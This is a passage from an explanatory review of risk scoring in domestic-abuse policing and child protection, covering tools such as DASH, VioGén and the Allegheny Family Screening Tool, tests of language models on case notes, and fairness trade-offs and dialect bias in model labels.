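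The researchers then compared how much each DASH answer changed the officer's grade with how much it changed the chance of a violent repeat. If the abuser had threatened to kill the victim, the chance of a high grade rose by 11.5 percentage points more than the chance of a repeat did. The gap was 9.2 points for threats to the children and 8.4 points for an injury in the current incident. Nearly every "yes" made officers more likely to choose a high grade, but with the other answers held constant, a "yes" to 13 of the questions went with a lower chance of a repeat.

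Officers also paid more attention to rare warning signs than to common ones. Strangulation, the use of weapons and the victim's isolation raised their grades. The abuser's problems with alcohol or drugs did not, although they were present in nearly 40% of incidents and predicted repeats. Grogger attributes this to a known bias in which people give too much weight to features that seem typical of the outcome they fear. Officers had little chance to correct it, because they received little training in risk assessment and seldom learned what happened after they left.

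Some of the apparent overreaction may be sensible. Killings are too rare to affect these results much, so the results mostly reflect assaults with injury. An officer who takes a death threat very seriously may be trying to prevent a murder, and a study of repeat assaults can't show whether that caution is mistaken.

### Spain's VioGén

VioGén, the Spanish system, gives officers less discretion. Spain's Interior Ministry launched it in 2007 to track cases of violence against women by current or former partners. Turner and colleagues note that Portugal has since adapted it. After a complaint, an officer completes a form about the incident, the man's behaviour and the woman's circumstances, and the software calculates a risk level. The version introduced in 2019 had 35 items and five levels: unappreciated (no specific risk found), low, medium, high and extreme. Officers can raise the level but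 can't lower it.

The VioGén risk level sets the minimum protection and the deadline for a new assessment on a second form, which was 72 hours for extreme risk, 7 days for high, 30 days for medium and 60 days for low. A timely reassessment can pick up a change such as a breached restraining order, whereas a DASH grade describes one incident.

*Eficacia predictiva de la valoración policial del riesgo de la violencia de género* (López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and Andrés-Pueyo, 2016) reported an AUC of 0.71 for the original form. This is well above the DASH results, but the outcomes and follow-up periods differ, and two of the three researchers worked for the ministry that runs the system. Eticas, a Spanish foundation, asked for access to the data but didn't get it, so its *External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) relied on public statistics and interviews with women who had been through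 the process. The audit criticised the lack of independent oversight and how rarely officers changed the automatic rating.

The New York Times reported in 2024 that at least 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of those killings, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. One of them was Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her seven weeks after police sent her home with a low rating.

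Those 55 deaths show that women with low ratings can be in danger, but not that the ratings are random. Most women in the system have one of the two lowest ratings. If that share were 80%, random ratings would put about 78 of the 98 women who died in those two levels, not 55. A tool can rank danger better than chance and still leave most of the women who die with too little protection, because a small risk across a very large group causes many deaths.

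### Scores in child protection

American child welfare agencies began using risk questionnaires in the 1980s. More than 30 states adopted one of them, the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), in which the caseworker rates the family on a series of factors. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) compared these ratings with caseworkers' notes on the same families in 2,000 cases.

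Caseworkers' notes and risk forms often disagreed. Caseworkers had marked "no risk" for the matching item on the form in 31.5% of cases where their notes described an unsafe home, and in 22.6% where the notes described a lack of basic resources. For the child's ability to protect themselves, the form had a rating of moderate or higher in 45% of cases where the notes indicated no risk. Saxena and colleagues stress that these aren't error rates, because the same person produced both accounts and either could be the better one. A caseworker might record on the form that abuse took place, then explain in the notes that the other parent has made the child safe.

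The parent's cooperation with the agency was one of the strongest predictors of the overall risk rating. Caseworkers score both, so a parent who argues with a caseworker can get a worse rating on both. A formula trained on the forms would then treat the argument as evidence of danger.

*Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (Washington, 2025) describes New York City models that score families using more than 260 data points about each one. At least 70 come from caseworkers' assessments, and at least 21 concern enrolment in therapy programmes. The city's child welfare agency uses the scores to decide how closely to monitor investigations and whether a family is ready to leave preventive services. Some of the 13 parents Washington interviewed had accepted "voluntary" services because they feared court action or losing their child. Their enrolment may therefore reflect that pressure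 more than a need for therapy.

#### Allegheny County

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016 to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. It produces a score from 1 to 20 without a questionnaire, using records the county already holds, such as earlier referrals, time in the county jail and use of public mental health services. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, though a supervisor can override this.

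The first version estimated the chance of another referral within two years if staff screened out a report, and the chance that the county would remove the child from home within two years if they investigated it. The second version, which the county adopted in 2018, predicted only removal.

In the county's independent evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County's Child Welfare Office*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) found that hotline staff became moderately better at choosing reports that needed further action, without investigating many more of them. But they measured need partly by whether the agency went on to open a case, so the evaluation couldn't show that fewer children came to harm.

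Vaithianathan and colleagues, who developed the tool, later compared its scores with hospital records in *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model for Screening Child Maltreatment Referrals* (2020). They found that children with the highest scores were treated in hospital for injuries much more often than children with low scores. This is stronger evidence than a match with removals, because caseworkers don't decide which children go to hospital with injuries. The finding shows that the scores are related to harm, but a simpler score might be related to it just as closely.

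Critics object mostly to the tool's design. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), Virginia Eubanks points out that a parent who uses public mental health care leaves a record in the county's data, while one who pays for private therapy does not. *The Devil is in the Details* (Gerchick et al., 2023) adds that some items record whether a person has *ever* been in jail or in public treatment. The answers to those items stay the same even for a mother who recovered from an addiction ten years ago.

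#### Illinois

Illinois stopped using a commercial scoring tool called Rapid Safety Feedback in 2017. The head of the state agency said it "didn't seem to be predicting much." The Chicago Tribune reported that year that the software had rated more than 4,100 children as having at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury within two years, including 369 at 100%. The alerts alarmed caseworkers, who couldn't give that many children urgent attention. Several children died in cases that the software had not rated as high risk.

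If the percentages had been real probabilities, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered serious injuries, but far fewer did. A tool can rank cases fairly well even when its percentages are far too high. A check of how many children with scores near 90% in past data had come to harm would have revealed the problem before any caseworker saw an alert.

### Why removal and re-arrest are poor stand-ins for harm

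Researchers use outcomes such as removal because agencies record them reliably, whereas much abuse goes undetected. But removal is the agency's decision and depends on which families it is watching. For example, two groups of 100 families might each have 10 children in serious danger. Caseworkers visit the first group often and remove 8 of those children, but they rarely visit the second and remove only 2. A model trained on removals would rate the first group's risk four times as high. If the agency then sent more caseworkers to that group, they would remove more children, which would seem to confirm the rating.

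Removing a child can also be a mistake, and a model trained to predict removal learns to repeat it. Censoring is a separate problem, because a family that solves its problems with the agency's help counts as low risk in the data, even if the child was in great danger when the report came in.

Re-arrest has similar faults. According to Black and colleagues, police are more likely to arrest an abuser who is still there when they arrive or whose victim is willing to make a formal statement. An abuser who leaves quickly and frightens his partner into silence will therefore look safer than one who does neither, so his control over her, which is a sign of danger, could be mistaken for a sign of safety.

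Counting all reports to police avoids some of this, but still misses much repeat violence. Black and colleagues describe a Minnesota experiment, published in 1984, that randomly assigned how officers should respond to domestic violence. In police records, 13% of the men in the arrest group and 26% of those in the baseline group were violent again. In interviews with victims, the figures were 19% and 37%. Police records missed about three in ten repeat cases in both groups, so they could still be used to tell which response worked better. They would have been misleading if arrest had made victims less willing to call again.

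The Manchester outcome excludes controlling behaviour, which can do serious harm without physical violence, and assaults that cause no visible injury. If a woman's partner controls her money and movements, a high grade for her counts as a false alarm unless he also injures her and someone reports it.

### Lessons for models that read text

A language model trained to reproduce an agency's past grades would also learn the staff's errors. A model that copied Manchester's officers perfectly would have a kappa of 1 with them and would miss 1,702 of the 1,917 violent repeats. Agreement with staff is much weaker evidence of accuracy here than in finding a stated need, because the staff were guessing about the future.

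Censoring and poor stand-ins for harm would affect a text model that predicts harm as much as any other tool. Both problems would get worse once staff acted on the model's flags, because the next training data would contain fewer attacks on the people it had correctly flagged. An agency could reduce these problems by recording what help each person received and by checking predictions against outcomes it doesn't control, such as injuries treated in hospital. Neither problem arises when a model only labels what a record describes. For example, a label showing that a man was sleeping in a doorway is still correct if someone finds him a bed the next day.

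The Manchester results also suggest checking what a language model adds to data the force already has. A model given the note "victim states partner has no police history" will probably treat the claim as true, although a database search taking seconds might prove it false. Any test of a language model should therefore compare it with a simple formula based on past calls and offences, with both flagging the same number of cases.

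Other findings are less transferable. DASH and WARM depend on a worker to turn a conversation into ticked boxes, and some of their weaknesses come from that step. A model that reads the notes could use details that no box covers, such as the unsafe homes that caseworkers described but marked as "no risk." But a fixed formula always gives the same score for the same answers, and anyone can inspect its weights. The small model that Relins and Birks used on police logs had neither of these advantages.

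Extra detail may not improve predictions. Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier found that more skilled officers predicted better when they used information from outside the questionnaire, while less skilled officers predicted worse when they used the same kind of information.

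## Whether the text helps predict later harm

Researchers can test whether case notes improve a prediction by building the same model with and without them. Field and colleagues did this in the American county whose 3.1 million notes they studied. As in Allegheny County, call screeners there see a score from 1 to 20 that reflects how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years if the county investigates. Removal is a poor measure of harm, so the experiment mainly tests whether notes help predict the agency's own later decisions.

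### The same model with and without notes

Both versions of the model used 818 facts about each referral, from the same kinds of records as the Allegheny tool. One version also used staff notes about the child from the previous year. Field and colleagues reduced these notes to weighted counts of 1,000 words, half associated with removal and half with no removal. This method is much older than today's language models and ignores word order, so "mother hit father" and "father hit mother" produce the same counts.

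The test set had 14,417 records, one for each child in each referral, and 4,133 of them had notes. Field and colleagues treated the highest-scoring quarter as flagged, because the county had used that threshold for mandatory investigation. In the table, misses are the share of removed children whom the model didn't flag, and false alarms are the share of non-removed children whom it flagged.

| | Without note words | With note words |
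|---|---|---|
| All records: AUC | 0.758 | 0.763 |
| All records: misses | 44.0% | 43.6% |
| All records: false alarms | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Records with notes: AUC | 0.698 | 0.719 |
| Records with notes: misses | 40.5% | 29.8% |
| Records with notes: false alarms | 31.8% | 40.3% |

The drop in misses from 40.5% to 29.8% looks like a large benefit. But the model could flag only a quarter of all records, so each extra flag for a child with notes meant one fewer for a child without them. Subtracting the results for records with notes from the overall results gives a rough picture of both groups:

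| | Children removed | Found without note words | Found with note words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records with notes | 810 | 480 | 570 |
| Records without notes | 1,260 | 680 | 600 |
| All records | 2,070 | 1,160 | 1,170 |

The model found about 90 more of the removed children who had notes and about 80 fewer of those who didn't, so its miss rate for children without notes rose from about 46% to 52%. If the county had adopted this version, it would have found hardly any more children overall. It would mostly have shifted its attention to families it already knew, making it easier to overlook a child in danger whose family was new to the agency.

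### Why having notes raised the score

A child without notes has a count of zero for all 1,000 words, so almost any word in a note indicates that the agency has recently dealt with the family. Field and colleagues found that the model treated this contact as a sign of risk, whether or not the child was later removed from home. Among children with notes, adding the words raised the average score from 14.5 to 15.8 for those the county later removed. The average rose even more for those who stayed at home, from 11.2 to 13.2.

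This had some basis, since by the same rough calculation the county removed about 20% of the children with notes and 12% of the others. The words also added a little information beyond the presence of notes, since the AUC rose even among children with notes. But the model could not use a reassuring note to lower a family's score to what it would have been without any notes, or at least it rarely did.

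Field and colleagues warn that a tool like this could encourage repeated investigations of the same families. Each investigation produces more notes, which could raise the family's score at the next referral even if the investigator found nothing wrong. An agency can check for this by reporting errors separately for families with and without notes. This check would be just as useful for a modern language model.

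### Results by race

Across all records, the false-alarm rate was 1.1 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children without the notes, and about 0.4 points higher with them. The racial gap in the share of children flagged also fell slightly, from 3.2 to 2.7 points. Field and colleagues conclude there is little evidence that the text made racial bias worse.

The results for children with notes are less reassuring:

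| Children with notes | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms without note words | 33.4% | 30.7% |
| False alarms with note words | 43.6% | 37.4% |
| Misses without note words | 40.6% | 41.5% |
| Misses with note words | 28.2% | 32.7% |

The gap in false alarms more than doubled, from 2.7 to 6.2 points. Misses also fell further for Black children, so the model was flagging more of them whether or not the county later removed them from home. People who see an investigation as help may consider this an improvement, but a parent investigated without good reason probably would not.

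The overall gap could shrink while this one grew because white children in the test were more likely to have notes (33%, compared with 27% of Black children). When the model raised scores for having notes, it raised them for a larger share of white children. In a county where Black families had more notes, the same model could easily widen the overall gap. Field and colleagues caution that other models or other groups of cases might give different results, and that removal decisions may already reflect racial bias.

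### Notes that already contain the decision

In a separate experiment, Field and colleagues used notes that staff typically wrote during the investigation, after the screening decision. These notes improved the predictions far more. The AUC rose from 0.759 to 0.805 for removal and from 0.772 to 0.861 for whether the agency would accept the family for services.

The most useful words for predicting removal included "foster" and "placement". A caseworker who writes about foster homes may already be planning a removal, so the model's prediction partly reflects a decision that staff have begun to make. Such a model couldn't help a call screener, because the notes don't exist when the call comes in. Anyone testing a model on old files has to leave out everything written after the point when staff would have used the prediction. Otherwise, the test will greatly overstate how well the model would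 work in use.

Field and colleagues also tried RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and it did worse than counting words. Among records with notes, its AUC was 0.67 with both the notes and the other facts, compared with 0.72 for the version with word counts. RoBERTa could process only 512 words or parts of words at a time, so it received just the end of each child's notes. Its vocabulary also lacked words that matter in this work, such as "custody" and "spank", so it had to split them into parts. Current models can process a whole file and have been trained on far more text, so RoBERTa's result is now mostly of historical interest.

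### Two older tests with agency records

English pilots had already produced discouraging results in 2020. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research organisation, spent 18 months building models with four councils. The councils chose eight outcomes to predict, such as whether a child would go onto a protection plan or into care within six to twelve months of a contact. These are council decisions, as in the American experiment. The researchers compared models that used only data such as demographics and past contacts with models that also used text from social workers' reports.

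On average, the models missed four out of five children who went on to have the outcome, and six out of ten flags were wrong, according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*. Adding text improved some models and made others worse. Michael Sanders, one of the researchers, said this surprised him because his earlier work in a single borough had found a large benefit from text. He suggested that text is especially likely to change as computer systems, working practices and staff change. For example, if a council introduces a form that asks about domestic abuse in every case, the phrase "domestic abuse" will no longer mark a case as unusual.

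*Machine learning in children's services* (CYP Now, 2021) reports that none of the 24 models reached the researchers' pass mark, an average precision of 0.65. Average precision measures how well a model keeps true cases near the top of its ranking. A random ranking scores about the same as the base rate, which was between 2% and 7% for seven of the eight outcomes, so a model could do much better than guessing and still miss the pass mark.

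If 50 of 1,000 children will have the outcome, a model with the pilots' average error rates would flag 25 children, 10 of them correctly. Choosing 25 children at random would find only one or two of the 50, so the flags might be useful as an extra prompt to staff. But the model would miss the other 40, so it would be dangerous to treat an unflagged child as safe.

Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, tried to predict whether children would return to their parents. They applied topic modelling to notes on 277 families from an agency in the US Midwest to estimate how much of each family's notes concerned each of 19 topics. They compared these topics with scores from two common questionnaires, one completed by parents and one by caseworkers.

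The best model using only questionnaire scores was right about 86% of families, but it found only 16.7% of those in which the children did not return. The best model using only topics from the notes found 35.7% of them, though its overall accuracy was 70%. These detection rates correspond to 1 of 6 families for the questionnaire and 5 of 14 for the topics, which is far too few to tell which model detects more. The topic model flagged about 21 of its 84 test families, and flagging 21 at random would have found three or four of the 14.

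Combining topics with questionnaire scores didn't help either, and most of the combined models identified none of these families. This result is particularly poor because the researchers used each family's whole set of notes and, where available, questionnaire scores from the end of the case. Moon and colleagues conclude that neither source can reliably predict the outcome, and that notes are more useful for understanding how a case developed. However, topic shares discard most of a note's content. They can show that a family's notes are often about visits, but not whether the visits went well.

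### ChatGPT and 581 social workers

A language model can also make a forecast from a referral without being trained on past cases. *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare* (Wilkins and Benett, 2025) compared ChatGPT's forecasts with those that 581 social workers in England had made for an earlier study. It used GPT-3.5, which was already old when the paper came out and is now several generations behind.

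The 12 referrals came from one council in 2020. In one, a mental health nurse is worried about an 11-year-old boy whose uncle uses and possibly sells drugs in the family home. The mother is afraid of the uncle and feels unable to ask him to leave. ChatGPT and the social workers had to estimate, from 0 to 100, the chance that the council would hold a strategy meeting within 12 weeks, and the chance that there would be another referral or the boy would come into care within six months. Every referral also had two multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about the council's immediate response and the kind of plan the child would have within 12 weeks.

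The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a forecast and what happened:

BS = (1/N) Σₜ Σᵢ (fₜᵢ − oₜᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, f is the forecast chance of option i on question t, and o is 1 if that option happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Suppose a social worker gives a 70% chance of another referral, and therefore a 30% chance of none:

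| What happens | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Another referral | (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² | 0.18 |
| No other referral | (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² | 0.98 |

A forecast of 50% scores 0.50 either way. Squaring makes confident mistakes expensive, so a forecaster who isn't sure does better by admitting it.

ChatGPT's average score was 0.42 and the social workers' was 0.49. A score of 0.49 is barely better than guessing if a question has two options, because guessing then scores 0.50. With four options, giving each a 25% chance scores 0.75. There is some doubt about how Wilkins and Benett scored these questions, because their worked example gives 0.32 for a forecast that scores 0.24 under their formula. This matters less for the comparison between ChatGPT and the social workers, provided the two were scored the same way.

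#### What 12 referrals can show

Wilkins and Benett report that ChatGPT beat the average social worker on 11 of the 12 referrals. Several of those differences were small, and in one case both scores round to 0.34. On the remaining referral, about possible sexual exploitation of a teenage girl, ChatGPT did much worse, scoring 0.66 against the average social worker's 0.48 (lower is better).

The study's test of the difference between ChatGPT and the social workers gave a p-value of 0.065, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. If there were really no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 6.5% of the time. This doesn't show that ChatGPT and the social workers were equally good. The test also treated the two sets of scores as unrelated, although both came from the same referrals and some referrals were harder than others. Comparing the published scores referral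 by referral gives a p-value of about 0.054 and a 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT's advantage of roughly 0 to 0.13. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no advantage to one twice as large as the study found.

Having 581 social workers doesn't solve this problem. A sample that large gives a quite precise estimate of their average performance on these 12 referrals, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT would do on other referrals. ChatGPT also made only one forecast per question, so another run might have produced a different score.

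ChatGPT may have gained its advantage without being better at telling serious cases from minor ones. Wilkins and Meindl (2023), in *Can Social Workers Estimate the Likelihood of Future Actions and Events?*, analysed the social workers' 21,193 forecasts and found that they overestimated the chance of most events:

| Social workers' forecast | How often the event happened |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 13% |
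| 20–39% | 24% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 60% |

Even events that social workers considered certain happened only 65% of the time. Events with higher forecasts did happen more often, but most of the forecasts were too high. Lowering them without changing their order would improve the Brier score but would not change which family came first in triage. Wilkins and Meindl suggest that social workers may have learned to overestimate because people blame them much more for missing abuse than for intervening unnecessarily.

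The comparison also averages the individual social workers' scores, which is harsher than scoring their average forecast. If one worker gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 30%, and it happens, their scores are 0.02 and 0.98, an average of 0.50. Their average forecast of 60% would score 0.32. Social workers usually discuss difficult cases with a supervisor or colleagues, so although ChatGPT did slightly better than the typical individual, it may not outperform a team. The best individual scored 0.22, far better than ChatGPT, although with so few referrals some of that may be luck.

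Most of the questions were about what agencies or parents would do, such as whether a social worker would manage to visit the father at home, and none was directly about whether anyone would injure the child. Good answers could help a manager plan work, but they are only weak evidence that a model can identify a child who will come to harm.

### Following a case over time

A model can also help with decisions about the future by tracking what has changed. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* describes a test at a large Canadian child welfare agency that wanted to know why some families stayed involved with it longer than necessary. The researchers used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to check case notes against each family's service plan. The model summarized each note, then answered yes or no to whether the note showed progress or work on a particular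 activity in the plan.

One researcher labelled 6,031 notes from 100 cases by hand, asking two colleagues at the agency about the unclear ones. Agreement with the model was better in short cases than in long ones:

| Length of case | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 0.60 |
| 233–387 days | 0.40 |
| 388–840 days | 0.47 |

The notes were about equally long in all the groups, so longer notes don't explain the difference. The model did less well in the long cases that the agency most wanted to understand. Its false alarm rate rose slightly in longer cases, while its miss rate stayed about the same. At a kappa of 0.60, the labels could help a caseworker find notes about an unfinished task or notice that nobody has worked on a goal for a while.

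Longer cases also tended to develop problems that their plans didn't cover, so in cases of more than 388 days, the share of notes related to the planned activities fell in the second half. For example, the plan might be for a parent to improve contact with a child, and then a court might put the parent under house arrest. The notes would then be about the arrest and its consequences, and a model that only checked for progress on contact would find little.

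The researchers conclude that the language tools could signal progress and departures from the plan, but failed to detect changes of course that took a social worker's training and discretion to recognise. Caseworkers would have wanted early help with those cases. A long run of notes unrelated to the plan could still usefully prompt a supervisor to look at a family again, but the supervisor would have to read the notes to find out whether the new problem was as minor as a missed bus or as serious as a violent partner moving back in.

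## Differences in error between groups

An average error rate can hide a group for which the model works badly. Suppose 90% of the people in need belong to one group, and the model misses 8% of them and 28% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is 10%, and someone who saw only that figure would have no reason to check the smaller group.

### How a gap can arise

Some people are more likely than others to have a record. Field and colleagues cite research suggesting that American doctors may report suspected abuse more readily when an injured child is Black, even if the injuries are similarly severe. A model that read the resulting referrals without error would still direct more attention to Black families, and it couldn't flag a white child whom nobody reported.

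Staff may also describe people differently. One officer might write that a man was "confused, possibly unwell", and another that a similar man was "drunk and abusive". A model that relies on the text will probably find signs of illness only in the first record.

The model may also interpret the same facts differently for different groups, for example by treating slang as a sign of aggression. A better model or prompt can correct this, but it can't recover information missing from the record, such as a symptom the officer left out or a call nobody made.

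### Equal miss rates or an equal meaning

An agency that wants to treat two groups equally could aim for equal miss rates, so that the model misses the same share of people in need in each group. It could also aim for calibration, which means that among records with a given score, the same share are true cases in each group.

Both aims sound reasonable, but they usually conflict when base rates differ. Suppose a tool gives every record a high or a low score, and staff read only the high ones. In both groups, 50% of high-scoring records and 5% of low-scoring records are true cases, so the scores mean the same. Each group has 1,000 records, but more of group A's score high:

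| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 200, including 100 true cases | 100, including 50 true cases |
| Low score | 800, including 40 true cases | 900, including 45 true cases |
| Base rate | 14% | 9.5% |
| True cases missed | 40 of 140 (29%) | 45 of 95 (47%) |
| Other records flagged | 100 of 860 (12%) | 50 of 905 (6%) |

The tool misses nearly half of the people in need in group B. To reduce that share to 29%, staff would also have to read about 357 of group B's low-scoring records. Only 5% of those records are true cases, so the precision of group B's flags would drop from 50% to 15%, and a flag would no longer indicate the same likelihood of need in both groups.

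The gap in error between groups can be just as large with a more detailed score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score applied to two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At one shared cut-off, precision is similar (73% and 69%), but the miss rate is 28% for the first group and 53% for the second.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that links these measures:

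FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has the same precision for two groups with different base rates, its false-alarm rate (the share of records without the problem that it flags) and its miss rate can't both be equal across the groups.

Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, the tool rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The supplier replied that a high rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Given those rates, a tool with equal precision and equal miss rates for both groups must have a false-alarm rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

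As *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out, two groups can therefore have both equal precision and equal miss rates, but only if one group has more false alarms. The tool also has to be accurate enough, and the one in the table isn't for group B, because it gives staff no way to tell which low-scoring records are true cases.

Which measure matters more depends on what a flag leads to. If it prompts an outreach worker to read a log again, a miss does more harm than a false alarm, so equal miss rates across groups are a sensible aim. If it can lead to a child protection investigation, families also have good reason to care about false alarms.

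The conflict between these measures shrinks as a tool becomes more accurate, and a tool that made no errors would satisfy all of them. This is a more realistic goal when a tool labels needs stated in a record than when it forecasts harm.

### Changing only the stated race or sex

A counterfactual test changes a person's stated race or sex in a record, and nothing else, then checks whether the label changes. Relins and colleagues ran one on 100 Boston police reports, each about one clearly identifiable person. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each report in 15 versions, one for every pairing of sex (female, male or unknown) and race (Asian, Black, Hispanic, white or unknown). Each of the study's five combinations of model and prompt then labelled all 1,500 versions for the four needs.

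They analysed the labels with a mixed-effects logistic regression:

log(pᵢⱼ ÷ (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = β₀ + β₁ Raceᵢⱼ + β₂ Sexᵢⱼ + uⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the chance that version i of report j receives a positive or inconclusive label. The term uⱼ gives each report its own starting point, since some contain much stronger evidence than others. The β terms for race and sex measure how much stating them, rather than "unknown", affects the chance of such a label. Relins and colleagues converted these effects into percentage points.

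The researchers made 120 comparisons, covering four races and two sexes across four needs and five combinations of model and prompt. At the usual 5% threshold, about six would look significant by chance. They therefore used the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 ÷ 120, the next below 0.05 ÷ 119, and so on.

Few effects remained significant, and they formed no consistent pattern. The largest was a shift of 5.4 percentage points for Asian people when the small Llama model looked for alcohol dependence. With the custom prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama was 2.1 to 3.4 points less likely to flag homelessness when a report stated any race than when it stated none, so the gap between any two stated races was at most 1.4 points. GPT-4o was 2.8 points less likely to find alcohol dependence in a Black person and 2.0 points more likely to find it in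 a man.

This is good evidence that the word "Black" or "female" in a police report has little effect on these models' output. It is weaker evidence about miss rates, because the effects are averages over all 100 reports, most of which weren't about drinking. If about 25 were, and GPT-4o's whole 2.8-point drop occurred in those reports, it would flag Black people with a drinking problem about 11 points less often. The drop could equally come from fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement, and the published averages don't separate the two.

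### Summaries of men's and women's care records

A model's summary of a record can differ between groups in more ways than a label can. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested for such differences using 617 records from one London council. In each record, a social worker described an older person's needs in 200 to 500 words. Llama 3 produced a version of each record with the gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman kept only pairs in which matching sentences had the same number of words, not counting gendered words.

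Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, which produced 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, BART and T5, dated from 2019. The other two were small models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma. Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure, but Gemma showed many. Each column below covers the same number of summaries of otherwise identical records:

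| Uses in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The word "text" appears so often for women because Gemma tended to begin their summaries by describing the document instead of the person. One man "is a disabled individual who receives Direct Payments", while the matching summary for a woman "describes the care of Ms. Smith". Gemma wrote that another man went into hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but reduced these to "subsequent health complications" in the woman's version. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which any model had invented one, so the differences between Gemma's summaries for men and women came mainly from leaving out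 women's problems rather than inventing problems for men.

The totals for health terms differ by only 5% and 8%, so most women's summaries would probably be adequate. But a manager who uses a summary to decide how soon to visit could easily put the man with delirium ahead of the woman with "complications". The loss would also affect any label based on the summary. In the Canadian child welfare test, for example, a model summarised each note before answering questions about it. Rickman didn't test whether staff would make different decisions.

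*Sex and gender in digital mental health* cites the contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 as a reason to treat the choice of model as a clinical decision. That conclusion is fair, but the article also says Gemma recast women's symptoms as emotional, which doesn't match the word counts. The word counts show this pattern for BART, which used "emotional" 33 times for women and 6 times for men. The article also cites models trained to detect anorexia from social media posts, whose miss rate was many times higher for women than for men.

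Rickman's result for Llama 3 is only partly reassuring for police logs. Relins and Birks used a retrained version of Llama 3 and give no error rates by sex or ethnicity. Rickman also had to leave out records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific conditions, because swapping the gender would have changed the situation. Domestic violence is one of the subjects a police force would most want tested.

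### Dialect and other clues that a swap leaves in place

Replacing "Black male" with "white male" in a police record doesn't change the street where officers stopped the man, the words they quoted or the details they chose to record. Field, Waseem and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* that names and identity terms aren't enough to uncover a model's bias. They cite a study of software that guesses people's occupations from their biographies, in which gender gaps remained after the researchers removed names and pronouns.

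A swap also can't show what an officer would have written about a different person. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) raises this concern about software that classifies incident reports. It cites research on American crime news, where descriptions of the same crime vary with the race and gender of the offender and victim. Nobody knows how far this holds for police reports.

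Dialect can affect a model much more than a name does. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on yes-or-no questions about short texts. In an experiment that changed only the first name in a biography, using a Black name instead of a white one lowered the share of "yes" answers by 6.0 percentage points when the question was whether the person was self-disciplined, and raised it by 1.2 points when the question was whether the person was aggressive.

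The other experiment used 35 pairs of texts with the same content, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). For the AAVE versions, the share of "yes" answers was 77 percentage points lower on whether the tone was professional and 69 points lower on whether the speaker was educated. It was 15 points higher for anger and 9 points higher for toxicity.

The 77-point gap for professional tone has little bearing on case records, because judgments of professional tone depend partly on social convention. The 15-point gap for anger is more relevant. If a control room used a model to flag hostile callers, a gap of that size would lead to many more warnings about Black callers whose words an operator had typed out as spoken. But Törnberg's texts were deliberately full of dialect features, and only 9 of the 19 models individually had a statistically significant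 gap for anger. The study also didn't cover needs such as mental ill health or homelessness.

The hiring results show how an audit based on names can mislead. All 19 models rated people with Black names slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 points on average. When the clue to race was dialect instead of a name, hireability fell by 30.5 points. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the kind of bias that is easiest to check. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models described African Americans favourably when a prompt stated their race but unfavourably when only dialect implied it. A likely contributor is that African American English makes up less than 0.2% of the documents in major training datasets.

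British agencies would need to test the dialects their own callers and clients use. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) covers Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin as well as the two American varieties, and found that models' judgements about housing varied with both the racial identity and the prestige of the dialect. Redaction can add another problem, since the filter on the UK police logs may have removed unusual dialect words and spellings along with surnames.

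### Wording in 3.1 million child protection notes

Field and colleagues compared how staff in one American county wrote about Black and white families. Neither group consistently had more text. Referrals involving mostly Black clients had more words on average than those involving mostly white clients (1,485 against 1,324), but open cases involving mostly Black clients had fewer words a day (51 against 70).

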